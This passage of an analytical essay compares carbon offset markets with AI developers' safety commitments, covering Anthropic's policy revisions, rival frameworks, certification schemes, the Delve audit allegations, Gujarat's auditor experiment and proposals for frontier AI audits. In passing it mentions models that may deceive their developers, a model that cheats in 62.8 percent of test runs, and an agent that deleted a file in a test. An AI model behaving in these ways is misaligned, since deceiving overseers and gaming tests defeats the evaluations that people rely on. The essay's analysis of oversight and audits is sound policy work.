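Some of the looser rules replaced guesses. Anthropic's sixfold margin was meant as a buffer, so that a model that passed its tests would stay below the danger threshold even if its effective computing power grew sixfold. Anthropic dropped the figure because the science of testing couldn't support such precise predictions. California had no better basis for the size of its buffer but kept it.

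Other changes came close to when a rule would bind. Anthropic (2026) lists several requirements that it missed in the policy's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late. The company then doubled the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing them. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it also excluded more insiders from the threats the standard had to protect against. It argued that the standard mainly addressed the risk of many users getting weapons advice from an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one.

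The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic restructured its policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the old policy's higher levels might have needed security that no company could achieve alone. Anthropic therefore made the change "before we reach these higher levels".

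There is a good case for that timing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, though it warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The old promise was also less binding than many readers assumed. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if rivals didn't follow suit.

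But if a company withdraws a promise just before it becomes hard to keep, the promise only ever constrained the company when keeping it was fairly easy. Private forest programmes often accept weaker promises, requiring owners to store carbon for 20 to 40 years instead of California's 100. A seller who can guarantee only 20 years should say so, and a buyer should then pay less. Likewise, a developer that replaces a commitment with a goal deserves less trust for doing so, however good its reasons.

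Overall, Anthropic has weakened its promises to stop and strengthened its promises to disclose. The softer promises still have some value. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met a goal for automated testing of its biological safeguards almost three months early.

### What the rivals' frameworks allow

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards. The April 2025 revision added reports on how well safeguards work but made testing for political disinformation voluntary, according to Fortune (2025). It also introduced the clause on rivals described earlier. Before using that clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, and it must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

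Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels and a section on models that might deceive their developers. However, it said that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

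OpenAI may loosen its rules when a rival is careless. Anthropic's current clauses work the other way, holding it to a stricter standard when it has no close rival or when all its close rivals can make a strong case that their models are safe. In both situations, it promises to delay development if necessary. The weakness is that neither promise applies unless Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information, and in that case the clauses don't require it to delay.

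OpenAI and Anthropic have both put their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will keep changing its voluntary framework, including the parts that go beyond the law. Promises that exceed legal requirements are therefore the easiest to withdraw.

### Scores from 2025

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well companies keep such promises. Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the White House, most of them in 2023. The researchers turned these into a detailed scoring guide and gave credit only for what each company had made public. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

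A zero there means a company had published no qualifying evidence. The company may still have excellent security, and may have good reasons not to describe it in detail, but outsiders can't give credit for what they can't check.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52 percent. Most companies did not state how much risk they would accept or what capability would make them pause development.

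Both studies are about a year old or older and predate Anthropic's February rewrite, so they are not a sound basis for ranking companies today. They also grade disclosures and documents, not the behaviour of models. A company could raise its total score with a rewrite like Anthropic's if it gained more points for better reporting than it lost for weakening its promise to pause.

### Where the risk can go

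Delaying a release can move AI risk into a developer's own offices, because staff can use the model in the meantime, often with fewer restrictions than customers would have. Anthropic's policy partly covers this by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than those it has already analysed. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, and they amount to more than 40 percent of the ten weeks between its latest releases.

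Risk can also move to customers. Suppose a developer withdraws its code-running agent, and a customer builds the same agent on the developer's model. The developer's products now cause fewer incidents, but the total stays the same. Companies can cut their reported factory emissions the same way, by outsourcing production, which is why the Greenhouse Gas Protocol also counts supply-chain emissions. An AI incident count should likewise cover every product that uses the model, including those built by customers.

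Leakage to rivals is the hardest case, because developers use it to argue against stopping at all. Anthropic's policy warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. In carbon terms, this is a claim that leakage exceeds 100 percent. A simple formula shows what it requires:

leakage = share of use that moves to rivals × rivals' risk per use ÷ the paused model's risk per use

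If 84 percent of use moves to rivals, the same share as with the timber, and their models are equally risky, the leakage is 84 percent and the pause still removes 16 percent of the risk. If the rivals' models are 50 percent riskier, leakage is 126 percent and the pause increases total risk. The pause leaves total risk unchanged if the rivals' models are about 19 percent riskier. The formula omits Anthropic's point that a developer who pauses may lose the ability to do safety research. It also omits the chance that a pause leads others to slow down.

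Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for AI, so the argument could be right in one case and wrong in the next. A test may be under way, because Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), a 30 November report on an essay by the company's chief executive. Outsiders could estimate both parts of the formula if they could see how many customers switch, to which models, and how those models perform on the same safety tests.

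The pause also shows that a company can be more cautious than its written promises require. The April revision made explicit that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought fit, and presumably it can resume whenever it thinks fit too. A pause on general release also doesn't by itself stop staff from using a new model.

### What could serve as a buffer pool

A notice period is the least burdensome option. Anthropic has to publish a new version of its policy only by the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice. California's SB 53 requires developers to explain important changes, but allows them to do so afterwards. If developers had to give 90 days' notice before loosening their rules, one that releases a model every ten weeks would probably have to release at least one more under the old rules, and employees, customers and legislators would have time to object.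 Stricter rules could still take effect immediately.

A developer could try to avoid giving notice by presenting a change as a clarification. In July, for example, Anthropic amended its threshold for automated research to specify that AI tools would not cross it if they sped up research dramatically but overall progress stayed constant. A notice rule that applied only to openly weakened promises might not cover an amendment like that. It also would not cover any use of OpenAI's rival clause, which the company can use without amending its framework. Notice therefore has to cover definitions and exceptions as well as the main promises.

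A developer could make its promise expensive to break by putting money in escrow, which it would lose if it released a model without the promised safeguards. The sum would have to be enormous. If a new model brings in $100 million a day, a $1 billion deposit equals ten days of sales, and a developer facing a three-month delay might choose to lose the deposit. Someone independent would also have to decide whether the developer broke its promise, which is hard when the developer itself can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

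Insurance can compensate victims, and some reformers want insurers to take over part of the auditors' work. But insurers need a record of past losses to set a price, and they have none for AI catastrophes. California's contribution rates show how wrong guesses can be. Because thousands of customers can depend on a model with the same flaw, losses may also happen together, as they did in the fires of 2020 and 2021. And a payout can't reverse a pandemic in the way that CARB can replace a lost tonne with another.

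For the worst harms, the reserve has to take effect before anything goes wrong, so the nearest equivalent to a buffer pool is a safety margin like the one Anthropic dropped in 2024. With such a margin, a developer adds safeguards well before its tests show that a model is dangerous. Nobody yet knows how wide the margin should be, and a wide one would delay some harmless models. An outside body could start with a rough figure and revise it as evidence came in, provided the developer couldn't narrow the margin on its own.

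## Whether AI safety compliance can be bought

Delaying a model or adding safeguards early costs a developer money, and a company that faces a large cost will look for something cheaper to buy. Polluters found it in the carbon offset market, often legally. An AI developer could also buy compliance without fraud, by paying for a real safety improvement somewhere else while still selling a model that is as dangerous as before.

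Such a purchase could make up for the dangerous model only if AI risks were interchangeable, as tons of carbon dioxide are, and they mostly are not.

### Why one tonne can cancel another

Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere within a year or two, and much of it stays there for centuries. Warming depends on the total, so a tonne from an office boiler in London does the same harm as a tonne from a brick kiln in Vietnam. If the boiler's owner pays the kiln's owner to cut a tonne, the climate benefits as much as if the boiler's owner had cut it. Economists call such interchangeable things fungible. The physics behind offsets is sound, and they have failed mostly because sellers counted tonnes that nobody had cut or that later escaped.

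Many other pollutants aren't fungible. In the 1990s, regulators in Los Angeles let oil companies buy and scrap old cars instead of capturing the fumes from their tanker terminals. The cars had polluted the whole region, while the fumes, which contained the carcinogen benzene, were worst around the port. Even if scrapping the cars offset the fumes tonne for tonne, the people living next to the terminals benefited very little from the trade.

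AI misuse is even less fungible, because a person who wants to cause harm can choose which model to use. Suppose a regulator lets each model answer up to 5 percent of dangerous requests, and developers whose models stay below that limit can sell credits to developers whose models exceed it. Developers A and B each receive a million dangerous requests a year.

| | A's failures | B's failures | Total | Chance that ten tries at the weaker model succeed |
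|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail 5% of the time | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 40% |
| A fails 1%, B fails 9% and buys 40,000 credits | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 61% |

The last column is calculated as if each try were independent. The credits balance and A's improvement is real, but a determined criminal is better off after the trade because B's model is now easier to misuse and the criminal can use it instead of A's.

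Accident risk is more like carbon emissions, because the risks from different developers can be added together. If two developers each run an independent risk of 1 in 1,000 a year of causing a catastrophe, and one cuts its risk to zero while the other doubles its own, the combined risk stays at about 2 in 1,000. In principle, the first developer could sell the second a credit for its reduction. But both would have to know their risks to within a fraction of 1 in 1,000, and at present developers publish ratings like "low" and "very low", which can't be subtracted to work out the size of a credit.

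Testers can count smaller accidents, such as the deleted file in Gray Swan's test, but unlike carbon emissions, these accidents harm particular people. A tonne of carbon dioxide harms the same people wherever it is emitted, so they benefit equally whoever cuts emissions. A team that loses a file gains nothing when another company's agent leaves files alone, so an AI customer needs evidence about the model it is going to use.

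### What a developer can buy today

No product on the market offsets AI risk, but several can give a buyer the impression that someone has dealt with it.

| Purchase | What it shows | What a buyer may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a system for managing its AI, within a stated scope | The model passed a safety test |
| SOC 2 report | An accountant examined the company's controls over its information systems | The model behaves safely |
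| Paid evaluation | Someone ran certain tests on a certain version | The evaluator approved the release |
| Research grant | The company gave money to safety research | The company's own products are safer |
| Compute pledge | The company promised computing power to safety research | Researchers received it |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in December 2023, for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks that the company assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, keeps records and corrects problems. The company chooses what the certificate covers, which can be a single product or department. The standard sets no maximum rate of dangerous answers or cheating, so a company could in principle hold a certificate and sell a model that cheats in 62.8 percent of test runs, provided it managed that risk through its own documented process.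 The certificate also lasts much longer than a model. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, before it had released any Claude 5 model.

In the United States, licensed accountants issue SOC 2 reports. One kind covers whether controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a more demanding kind covers whether they worked over several months. A good report may show that only authorised staff could open the customer database. If the scope includes the company's model weights, the report may also give some evidence about whether a thief could steal the model. It gives no evidence about what the model does when someone asks for help with a pathogen. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, is revising the criteria, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA will accept comments until mid-January.

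A paid evaluation is the closest of these to a meter reading, because somebody has to run the model. Announcing an evaluation is much less informative than publishing its result, since a developer can truthfully advertise an outside review even if the reviewer disagreed with the developer, as METR partly disagreed with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold for automated research.

Research grants are the closest thing in AI to an offset, since a published technique can make every developer's models safer, including those of rivals who paid nothing. Suppose a grant leads to a method that cuts every model's cheating rate by a tenth. The funder has done a lot of good, possibly more than it could have done by improving only its own product. But if its own model cheated in 62.8 percent of runs before, its customers are still using a model that cheats in about 56.5 percent.

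### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", meaning how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. The promise did not include computing power that OpenAI secured later, so it was smaller than the fifth of OpenAI's total computing power that many people remember.

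Suppose a company has 100,000 chips when it makes such a promise, and reserves 20,000 of them for safety research. If its number of chips triples every year, it has 2.7 million in the fourth year, and the same 20,000 are 0.7 percent of the total. Over the four years, safety research would get 2 percent of the company's chip time, and the company would have kept its promise. Carbon accountants have the same trouble with targets that leave out the base year.

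The team apparently didn't get even the smaller amount. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited people familiar with the team's work who said it never received the promised resources. According to Quartz's summary of that reporting, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's allocation never came close to 20 percent. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

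By then the team was gone. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was folding the team, announced ten months earlier, into its wider research. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eight more people who left in the following months, including cofounder John Schulman.

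The sources for the shortfall are anonymous, though Leike's complaint under his own name supports their account. Outsiders couldn't confirm or rule out the shortfall, because OpenAI had published neither a yearly schedule nor a record of what the team used. That summer Sam Altman, the chief executive, restated the commitment as at least 20 percent for safety efforts "across the entire company". This promise is much easier to keep, because the routine work of filtering a chatbot's answers could count toward it.

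A usable pledge would state the number of chip-hours, who may use them, which work counts and which years it covers. The company would also publish how many chip-hours it used each quarter. Even then, the pledge would measure resources rather than results, because twenty percent of a company's chips could produce a breakthrough or nothing at all.

### The allegations against Delve

Very few people can see how an auditor arrived at a company's SOC 2 report, although anyone can see whether the company holds one. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits quickly. Two MIT dropouts founded the start-up in 2023. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

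In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a Delve client accused the company of selling compliance without substance. The writer alleged that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then rubber-stamped them (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer also described ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and a public "trust page" that listed security measures before the client had done any work. Delve denies faking evidence or reports.

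According to the writer, Delve first offered their company SOC 2 for $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000 after learning of a competitor. The lower price also included certification to ISO 27001, a security-management standard, and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems. Even if all $6,000 had gone to the penetration testing, it would have paid only $30 an hour and left nothing for the two audits. This is one client's account of one negotiation, but any buyer can do the same calculation when offered an AI certificate.

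The writer also admits that the client adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. So on this account the client was partly at fault. It needed a report to close sales, and a stricter audit would have cost more and might have delayed those sales.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied that the company issues audit reports. It said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final reports, that Delve's templates are only starting points, and that reports under a common standard naturally resemble each other. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, the founder, Kaushik, conceded that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" and announced that it was removing some audit firms from its network and halting automation that interacts with audits. He also said that an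 attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign. The Tech reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had dropped Delve from its directory.

Neither side is neutral. Delve is right that similar wording proves little, since honest audits against the same standard would share a lot of text. Identical risk assessments for a hospital supplier and a games company would be harder to explain. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, takes this view, although it doesn't mention Delve. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), SOC 2 audits do not meet professional standards if they ignore a client's particular risks and so end up with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

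The AICPA's remedy would work for AI too. Accountants who review other firms' work had often looked at a single SOC 2 file, but a copied report can look good on its own. The AICPA now advises them that one file is often not enough. If a firm looks risky, they may take about five files from different partners, compare them with each other and with earlier years, and ask whether the timetable was realistic. An AI buyer who doubts a certifier could ask for several of its reports on different developers. If a medical chatbot and a coding agent have the same risk assessment, the certifier probably examined neither closely.

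### Permits for computing power

A few researchers want to bring carbon-style trading to AI. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), the most detailed recent proposal, would have companies trade allowances for the power they use to run AI models for consumers. The scheme is meant to lower emissions and give small companies and universities a better chance, so its permits reward efficiency rather than safety.

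A public body would give each large company free allowances by this formula:

allowances = the company's computation × benchmark power per unit of computation × an adjustment factor

Suppose two companies each do 1,000 units of computation a year, the benchmark is 0.9 megawatt-hours per unit, and the adjustment factor is 1. Each gets allowances for 900 megawatt-hours. The efficient company needs only 800, so it sells its spare 100 to the wasteful one, which needs 1,000. The wasteful company therefore pays the efficient one for its excess energy use, as intended.

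However, if both companies double their computation the next year, they get twice the allowances and can together use 3,600 megawatt-hours instead of 1,800. The paper criticises ordinary credit programmes because total emissions can rise as an industry grows, but its own way of distributing allowances has the same weakness. Tightening the benchmark fast enough could offset this growth, but only if AI use grew more slowly than it has lately.

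Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would compute less under their scheme. In their model, a company gains from computation at a diminishing rate and pays *a* for each unit. A permit price *b* raises the cost of another unit to *a + b*, because the company must either buy a permit or give up the chance to sell one. The company's best amount of computation then falls from (*k/a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) to (*k*/(*a+b*))^(1/(*k*+1)), where *k* describes how quickly the gains diminish. With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, computation falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

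The proof assumes a company's allowances are fixed, but under the formula above they grow with its computation. If each extra unit of computation brings enough allowances for *β* units, that unit costs only *a + b*(1 − *β*). For a company at the benchmark, *β* is 1, so the permit price does not affect how much it computes. For the efficient company in the example, *β* is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, and with the same costs it would compute 10.7 units, more than it would with no scheme. Calculating allowances from an average of past years, as the European carbon market does, would delay this incentive but not remove it. The refrigerant plants that produced extra waste gas to earn credits had much the same incentive.

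Other problems from carbon markets would also arise. The adjustment factor could reward companies that run on clean power, so regulators would have to decide whether a certificate from a Norwegian dam counts. The scheme covers consumers' use of models but not training, so a developer could shift effort into training. The paper proposes free allowances to discourage companies from relocating, which it calls "AI leakage".

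A regulator could probably manage these problems, because electricity use can be metered and one tonne of carbon dioxide is interchangeable with another. But the scheme has no bearing on whether a model is safe. A developer would earn surplus allowances for an efficient model that helps people make weapons, and would need more allowances for a careful model that uses extra computation to check its answers.

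A tradable safety credit would face the harder problem shown by developers A and B. It would also be open to the same gaming as carbon offsets, since a developer could earn more credits by arguing for a lenient baseline or by starting from a carelessly built model. If outsiders found a way around the seller's safeguards a month after the sale, the buyer would already have used the credits to release its own model.

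Bornstein and Bedi briefly suggest a more promising option, a deposit that a developer gets back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. They compare it with bottle deposits, which brought back 95 percent of bottles in Michigan after a year. AI harms are harder to verify than returned bottles, because somebody would have to notice the harm and trace it to the right model before the period ran out. But the refund depends on the developer's own model, so the developer can't get it by paying for good behaviour elsewhere.

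### What certificates do well

Certificates are still worth having, mainly because they spread dull but useful habits. A company of ten people without a security specialist gets a list of tasks, and a large customer gives it a reason to do them. Even DeepDelver's hostile account describes employees spending half an hour each securing their laptops and recording the settings. A few of the laptops had no disk encryption, and Delve apparently approved them anyway, but the others may well have been safer afterwards.

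An AI management certificate could do the same for the thousands of businesses that build products on other companies' models. Many have probably never written down who can switch the system off. A cheap audit that makes them write this down will prevent some accidents, and a full evaluation of every product would cost far more than most could afford. Tomei and colleagues add that uncertainty about AI risk keeps large organisations from adopting AI, so a credible certificate could help sell a product as well as improve it. They point to cyber insurance as a precedent, since insurers charge businesses with weak security more or refuse to cover them.

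Certificates also give buyers a chance to ask questions. After the allegations, Delve acknowledged that its clients might be hearing from their own customers and purchasing departments, and offered free repeat audits and penetration tests. Inc. reported that the AI companies Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x were moving to rival platforms. Buyers have their own reason to keep asking, because companies that relied on a flawed certificate may be liable for it, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). *Rubber-Stamp Audits* (Kelly, 2026) urges company boards to question cheap, easy assurance themselves.

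That pressure came only after a leak and an anonymous exposé, which are poor substitutes for routine quality control. A buyer can apply pressure earlier by using certificates to shortlist suppliers, then choosing among them based on measured results for the actual model. If the buyer asks for the model's failure rate and the supplier sends its ISO certificate instead, the buyer should ask again.

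## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A buyer who asks for a model's measured failure rate has to trust whoever measured it. In carbon markets, the project developer selling the credits picks an auditor from the crediting programme's approved list, pays the fee and can pick a different auditor next time. Carbon auditing has worked this way for two decades. AI developers likewise choose their outside evaluators and negotiate the terms in private. An experiment on Indian factories has tested an alternative to this arrangement.

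### Every over-credited project had passed its audit

In July 2025, the journal Science published an editorial by Cynthia Giles, a former senior official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. They had examined 95 Verra projects in forest protection, rice cultivation and cookstoves that had clearly received too many credits. Auditors had approved every project, in a total of 305 audits. Of the 33 auditors then registered with Verra, 21 (64 percent) had worked on at least one of the projects. These figures appear in the pair's replies to the industry, reprinted in *Caveat emptor*, a post on REDD-Monitor, a website critical of offsets.

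The over-credited projects were bound to have a perfect pass rate, because Verra issues credits only to projects that pass an audit. Measuring how often auditors are wrong would also require counting the bad projects they rejected and the sound ones they approved.

The 64 percent doesn't show that most auditors are careless either. An auditor who wrongly approves one project in a hundred has a 63 percent chance of making at least one such mistake in 100 audits. The 12 auditors with no project on the list may be stricter, or they may be smaller or audit other kinds of project.

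The figures rule out the possibility that only two or three rogue firms were responsible, a problem Verra could have solved by striking them off. Giles and Coglianese blame the system in which the developer selects and pays the auditor. Auditors want to be hired again, and they also tend, mostly without noticing, to interpret unclear evidence in their client's favour. Giles and Coglianese consider offsets especially prone to this bias because so much about a credit is a matter of judgement.

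Verra replied within five days. It defended its oversight of auditors, pointed to its new methods and said the research behind the criticism seemed to have "worked backward from a predetermined conclusion". The auditors' trade association, IAVVB, accused Giles and Coglianese of selective sampling. Giles and Coglianese answered that they had never presented the 95 projects as typical, and that neither Verra nor IAVVB had disputed the conflict of interest. They said IAVVB had acknowledged "subjective bias" in auditing and had described the practical problems of removing it as unresolved.

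The association's better argument was that auditors only check whether a project followed the programme's rules, and that the programme is responsible for the credits. If an approved method produces an inflated baseline, even an honest auditor will pass the project. Changing who pays the auditor would not have helped in those cases. Giles and Coglianese reply, also correctly, that the market has long advertised auditors as a guarantee that credits are real. A buyer therefore needs to know whether the auditor checked that the claim is correct or only that the seller followed the rules.

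### Two years and 473 factories

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards were strong on paper. Auditors needed qualified staff and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports.

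A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $850 at the time), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At that price, auditors could hardly have taken all the required samples. Many of the most reputable auditors said they had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit, according to a policy report on the experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013).

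The main study is Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. With the regulator's help, the four economists took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and left 240 of them under the old rules. The other 233, chosen at random, had new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool instead of a fee from the plant.
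- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same place.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

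To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, divided by that pollutant's standard deviation, and averaged the results. An honest auditor makes errors in both directions, so the score should be close to zero. Near the end of the second year, they also back-checked some plants under the old rules. The average score there was −0.30, which means auditors were consistently reporting too little pollution.

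| At the end of the second year | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, a sensible range for an auditor to choose from when inventing a reading. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of dust readings were within the limit, but back-checks found that 59 percent were over it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, although the 39 percent in the table shows that some auditors still made up numbers.

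Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is much stronger evidence than the 95 carbon projects provide, because Duflo and colleagues compared similar plants and knew what each auditor should have found.

### Cleaner factories, but few more legal ones

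The plants under the new rules also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Both results make sense given how far over the limit many plants were. For one measure of water pollution, back-checks found an average of 191 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, against a limit of 30. A drop of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. A plant at the average could cut its pollution by that much and still be at about five times the limit. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so those plants had the most reason to clean up once it could believe the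 reports.

A few extremely dirty plants also affect the average. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were real because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

The regulator's powers were essential. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. If it had never acted on a bad report, plants would have had little reason to care that the reports were now accurate. More inspections alone achieved less. In a parallel trial, officials increased inspections from about two to four a year, and preliminary results in the policy report showed no significant fall in pollution.

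### Four changes at once

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, and groups that small are too few to measure anything reliably.

The changes also depend on each other. If auditors get a higher fixed fee but nobody back-checks their work, they can keep the money and invent the readings as before. Back-checks do less if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. And random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the laboratory work.

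Two findings suggest that monitoring and bonuses each matter on their own, though neither comes from a randomized comparison. Reported pollution had been drifting down, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy bonuses began in the second year. Auditors at plants under the old rules also became more accurate after a surprise back-check at one of their clients.

A reformer who copies only the cheapest part of the package therefore can't count on the 80 percent. Gujarat already had accreditation and compulsory rotation, and 29 percent of readings were still false. That is a reason to doubt that accreditation alone would make AI audits reliable, although nobody knows how bad the Gujarat audits would have been without accreditation.

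### What carries over to AI

Back-checks should work better in AI than they did in Gujarat. A factory's pollution can change in the ten days between two visits, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model, and a second team can run the same test on it months later. Suppose an auditor reports 200 test results and has altered 10 of them to look better. A second team that repeats a random 40 has about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the 10. A model's answers can vary between runs, so the team would have to repeat each test enough times to tell an altered result from chance variation.

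Judgements are harder to back-check than test results. Two competent teams can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a risk is "low", as METR and Anthropic did about the threshold for automated research. Disagreement alone doesn't show that anyone slanted the report. But if the auditors whom developers hire are consistently more optimistic than the teams that check them, that pattern would be equivalent to Gujarat's −0.30.

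Random assignment will be difficult until there are more auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, most of them small and more or less interchangeable. Very few organisations can assess a leading AI model, and some of them have worked for the developers they would audit. If only two are free of conflicts, a developer can easily prepare for both. Each new team with access to a model's internals also increases the risk of a leak.

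### Four levels of AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for AI audits. It proposes that auditors examine the company as well as the model, including the company's security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. It also defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the audit involves | Feasible? |
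|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly covers a particular system | Yes, and it matched the best practice of January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and covers more company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company | Not yet |
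| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2, the two levels now within reach, can't rule out that the developer seriously misled the auditor. The employee-like access METR had at Anthropic seems to go beyond AAL-1, but METR's published review covered only one kind of risk, and AAL-2 requires a broader review of the company.

Brundage and colleagues write that developers now control evaluators' access, usually through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can influence the timing and scope of an evaluation and what the evaluator may publish. One such term gave Anthropic the right to veto METR's earlier review, a right it did not use. The paper proposes that auditors interview staff and see training records, model internals and computing budgets. Only part of the audit team would see the most sensitive material,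 and only on the company's premises.

The paper is much less definite about money. It recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also recommends urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but it doesn't endorse a particular one. That caution is reasonable, since nobody has tested the alternatives on AI developers and each would make auditors dependent on someone else. An auditor paid by an insurer has to keep the insurer happy, and one paid by a government agency depends on the agency's budget and politics.

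Many of the people who wrote the paper also have a stake in the subject. Some work at METR, at the testing company UL Solutions or at the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could get more work if audits became standard.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make some of this compulsory. It provides for two kinds of check, which differ in the same way as the two meanings of "carbon audit".

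A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would report whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily. Neither could own a stake in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result.

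The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, which means deciding whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report at least every six months and could examine models the company used only internally.

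Several of the rules would protect an IVO from pressure. It would have to show its independence from the AI industry to get a licence. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the findings before the government saw them. If the developer limited the IVO's access, the IVO would have to disclose that in its report.

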